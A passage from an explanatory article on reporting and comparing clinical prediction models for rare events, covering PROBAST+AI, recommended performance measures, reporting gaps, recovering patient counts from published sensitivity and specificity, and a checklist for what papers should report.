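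PROBAST+AI goes further, because its users have to decide whether the team measured performance appropriately, "for example, calibration, discrimination, and net benefit". But Moons and colleagues recommend assessing each model separately, so two models can both be rated at low risk of bias even if the comparison between them is unfair, for instance because the team tuned only one threshold. A reviewer who notices that a team chose its threshold on the test patients could object under the question about data leakage, which is the accidental use of the same information in developing and testing a model, but none of the 18 questions prompts the reviewer to check how the threshold was chosen.

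Moons and colleagues also separate bias from imprecision, so a study rated at low risk of bias may still have too few cases for a precise result.

### A core set of measures

Van Calster and colleagues are more specific about what to report. They assessed 32 measures on two criteria. One was whether the measure is proper. The other was whether it describes either statistical performance or the value of decisions, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and F1 was the only one that met neither. From these they chose a core set for most studies:

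- the AUROC
- a smoothed calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, with cases and non-cases shown separately

The published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same core set.

The plot of predicted risks is probably the least familiar item, but it would be useful for the invented cohort. It would show how little model B's risks vary, and so how many patients a small change in its threshold would reclassify.

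Van Calster and colleagues allow sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures if a study reports them together and in addition to the core set. They apply the same rule to the positive and negative predictive values. They advise against accuracy, the Youden index, F1, the Matthews correlation, the AUPRC and the partial AUROC.

The core set describes one model at a time, and Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly discuss comparisons. They do stress that competing models should be tested on the same patients, and they suggest that proper overall measures such as the Brier score are more useful when comparing models. A team comparing two models on 25 events also needs a shared operating point and a paired test, which the core set does not include.

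### Where other experts disagree

*Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives different advice. A group of 73 experts, most from fields related to biomedical image analysis, agreed on a decision tree that researchers can use to choose a set of measures based on the properties of their problem. The table compares the advice of Van Calster and colleagues with the experts' advice on classifying whole images, the task closest to classifying patients.

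| | Van Calster and colleagues | *Metrics reloaded* |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended | The default |
| AUPRC or average precision | Inadvisable | An alternative to the AUROC for some datasets |
| F1 or F-beta | Inadvisable | An option if there is a rule for turning scores into classes |
| Calibration | Plot recommended | Measures added if the user wants to assess it |
| Net benefit or expected cost | Recommended | Recommended when the decision rule weighs costs and benefits |
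| Confidence intervals | For everything except clinical utility | For everything |

Some of this disagreement arises because *Metrics reloaded* also covers software that finds objects in an image, such as lesions on a brain scan. The number of places without a lesion is undefined, so true negatives can't be counted and specificity can't be calculated, which makes F-beta a natural choice. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims about such tasks.

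The two sets of advice do conflict on classifying patients, and the advice against F-beta is stronger. *Metrics reloaded* lets users set beta according to whether they worry more about false positives or false negatives, but the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed case under F2 still depends on the model and the prevalence. Both sets of advice call for more than one operating point. *Metrics reloaded* recommends always adding a measure that covers many thresholds, so a paper that reported only an F2 score and a sensitivity for each model would follow neither set of advice.

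Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, also object to the AUROC because it treats every threshold as equally relevant. They would select models by average net benefit or partial AUROC, calculated over the range of thresholds that clinicians find reasonable, and would check calibration near those thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues would accept net benefit but not the partial AUROC. Both groups support showing the decision curve over the reasonable range, so a team can avoid the dispute by doing that.

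### What papers report in practice

Few papers report most of the core set. In 2026, Alghoul and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of complications after abdominal surgery. Nine reported an explicit analysis of calibration. Seven (16%) reported a decision curve or net benefit, and probably only those seven could have reported the whole core set. Only 15 tested their main model on patients from a later period or another centre, or had independent investigators test it.

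It is harder to say how often papers explain their thresholds. Alghoul and colleagues list the information they collected from each study, including how the team handled missing data and class imbalance, but not how it chose its threshold. Cabitza and colleagues write in an editorial that researchers often use an arbitrary cut-off of 0.5 and commonly leave out confidence intervals, but they give no counts. There is better evidence on paired tests from the imaging conference, where only 13% of classification papers backed their claims of superiority with a significance test.

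*Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) reports how competitions in biomedical image analysis between 2018 and 2022 justified their choice of measures. A quarter justified them by saying that others commonly used them, and more than half gave no justification. Three competitions based their final ranking on two identical measures, which can happen because different fields use different names for the same measure, such as recall and sensitivity.

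*Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* cites many earlier studies that found poor reporting, especially in cancer research. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable practices in clinical prediction models*, looked for signs that researchers reanalyse their data until the result looks good. They collected AUROCs from published abstracts and found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Readers often treat these values as the borders between fair, good and excellent models. The pattern cannot show which papers are affected, but it suggests that threshold-free measures are also open to selective analysis. To prevent selective analysis, Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols in advance and sharing code and data.

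### Recovering the counts from a results table

Suppose a paper compares models A and B on 500 patients, states that 5% had the event, and gives the results below. It doesn't mention any thresholds. Its abstract concludes that B is better at finding cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 56% | 72% |
| Specificity | 79% | 38% |

A reader can start by working out the number of cases. A prevalence of 5% may be rounded, so there could be anywhere from 23 to 27 cases. But each sensitivity is a whole number of patients divided by the number of cases, and only 25 cases allow both 56% (14 of 25) and 72% (18 of 25). With 27 cases, for example, 15 of 27 rounds to 56%, but no whole number of patients gives 72%.

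That leaves 475 non-cases. A's specificity of 79% means it had between 373 and 377 true negatives, and B's 38% means it had between 179 and 182. The predictive values in the next table use the middle of each range, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 14 | 18 |
| False negatives | 11 | 7 |
| False positives | 98 to 102 | 293 to 296 |
| True negatives | 373 to 377 | 179 to 182 |
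| Positive predictive value | 12.3% (7.5% to 19.6%) | 5.8% (3.7% to 8.9%) |
| Event rate in the low-risk group | 2.8% (1.6% to 5.0%) | 3.7% (1.8% to 7.5%) |

The abstract now looks less convincing. B raised about 49 more false alarms for each extra case it found. Only 5.8% of the patients it classified as high risk had the event, hardly more than the 5% among all patients.

B has the higher sensitivity and A the higher specificity, so these two measures alone don't show which model is better. The event rates in the low-risk groups help to compare them. B's low-risk group is smaller than A's, yet a larger share of it had the event. Whenever this happens, the other model can reach the same sensitivity with fewer false alarms by also flagging some of its low-risk patients at random, as in the earlier comparison at the F2 thresholds. On these figures, A is the better choice even for a hospital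 that wants to find 72% of cases. However, the two event rates rest on only 11 and 7 missed cases, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the evidence for A is not conclusive.

The reader can also put limits on the result of the missing paired test. McNemar's test requires the number of cases that each model found and the other missed, which the paper doesn't give. But A found 14 of the 25 cases and B found 18, so they must have found between 7 and 14 of the same cases.

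| Cases found by both | Found only by A | Found only by B | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (the most possible) | 0 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.29 |
| 7 (the fewest possible) | 7 | 11 | 0.48 |

The difference in sensitivity is not significant in any of these situations. Even the less strict mid-p test gives a p-value of at least 0.06. The models clearly differ only in specificity, and that difference is far larger than chance would explain, however many false alarms they share.

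### Using other published figures as a check

Other reported figures can narrow the range of possible counts. *When "Positive" and "Negative" Aren't Enough*, a blog post by thediagnosticdetective, describes a study of 273 people with suspected tuberculosis of the lungs, 69 of whom had it. At the cut-off with the highest Youden index, the test had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 72%. Only a count of 59 true positives fits that sensitivity, but both 146 and 147 true negatives fit the specificity. The reported positive predictive value of 51% fits only 147. With 147 true negatives there were 57 false positives, so 59 of the 116 positive results were correct, which is 51%. With 146 it would have been 50%.

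Sometimes no whole numbers of patients match the reported figures. With 25 cases, sensitivity can only be a multiple of 4%, so a reported 57% could not come from a single count of those patients. It might be an average over cross-validation folds or a misprint, or some patients might be missing from the analysis. The figures for the Dutch discharge letters also did not match whole counts, apparently because the reported recall was an average over two classes.

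This method works best on small datasets, where each patient visibly changes the percentages. With 1,000 cases, about ten different counts would round to the same whole-number percentage for sensitivity, although an error of a few patients would hardly matter.

### What the table cannot show

However carefully someone reads the table for models A and B, it leaves these questions open:

- What the thresholds were, and how the team chose them. B might have a lower threshold by design or because F2 gave it one.
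- Whether the team chose the thresholds on the same 500 patients. If it did, the figures are probably optimistic, and a reader can't subtract the optimism without the individual scores.
- Which model ranks patients better. An ROC curve through A's operating point could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.44 to 0.91, and one through B's point from 0.27 to 0.83.
- Whether the predicted risks are right. The same table could come from calibrated models or from models whose risks are ten times too high.
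- How the models would perform at the threshold that the reader's own hospital would use. A reader can apply any exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms to the published counts, but can't move the thresholds to suit it.

Because an ROC curve never falls, the lowest possible AUROC is sensitivity times specificity, and the highest is 1 minus the product of the two error rates. If the curves also bend outwards, as they usually do, the lower limits rise to 0.68 for A and 0.55 for B, but the ranges still overlap widely.

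### What to report when comparing models on a rare event

All of these gaps are easy for the original team to fill. For a comparison like the one between A and B, a paper should include:

1. The number of events in each analysis, next to every sensitivity and its confidence interval. Readers who see "14 of 25" and "18 of 25" are less likely to mistake a difference of four patients for a reliable gap of 16 percentage points.

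2. The threshold for each model, the rule that produced it and the patients whose outcomes the team used to choose it. This prevents readers from crediting a model with sensitivity that came from a lower threshold, and it warns them of optimism. A dated protocol can show that the team fixed the threshold in advance.

3. All four counts for each model at a shared operating point, such as the same number of alerts or the same specificity. Without this, a model can appear to find more cases only because it flags more patients.

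4. A paired test, with the number of cases found by both models, by each one alone and by neither, and the same four numbers for false alarms. These eight counts stop readers from judging the difference by whether two confidence intervals overlap.

5. A calibration plot for each model, with its uncertainty. It guards against the assumption that a threshold of 10% means the same in both models. With 25 events, the paper should not present an unremarkable plot as proof of good calibration.

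6. The predicted risks from both models and the outcome for every patient, in a file that anyone can download. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers need only describe whether data are available, and "not available" is an acceptable answer. Van Calster and colleagues could not release their full ovarian tumour dataset for privacy reasons, but they did publish the predicted risk and the outcome for all 894 women. For models A and B, such a file would have 500 rows and three columns. With it, a reader could draw both curves, run the paired test, check calibration and compare the models at any threshold, including thresholds that the original team never considered.
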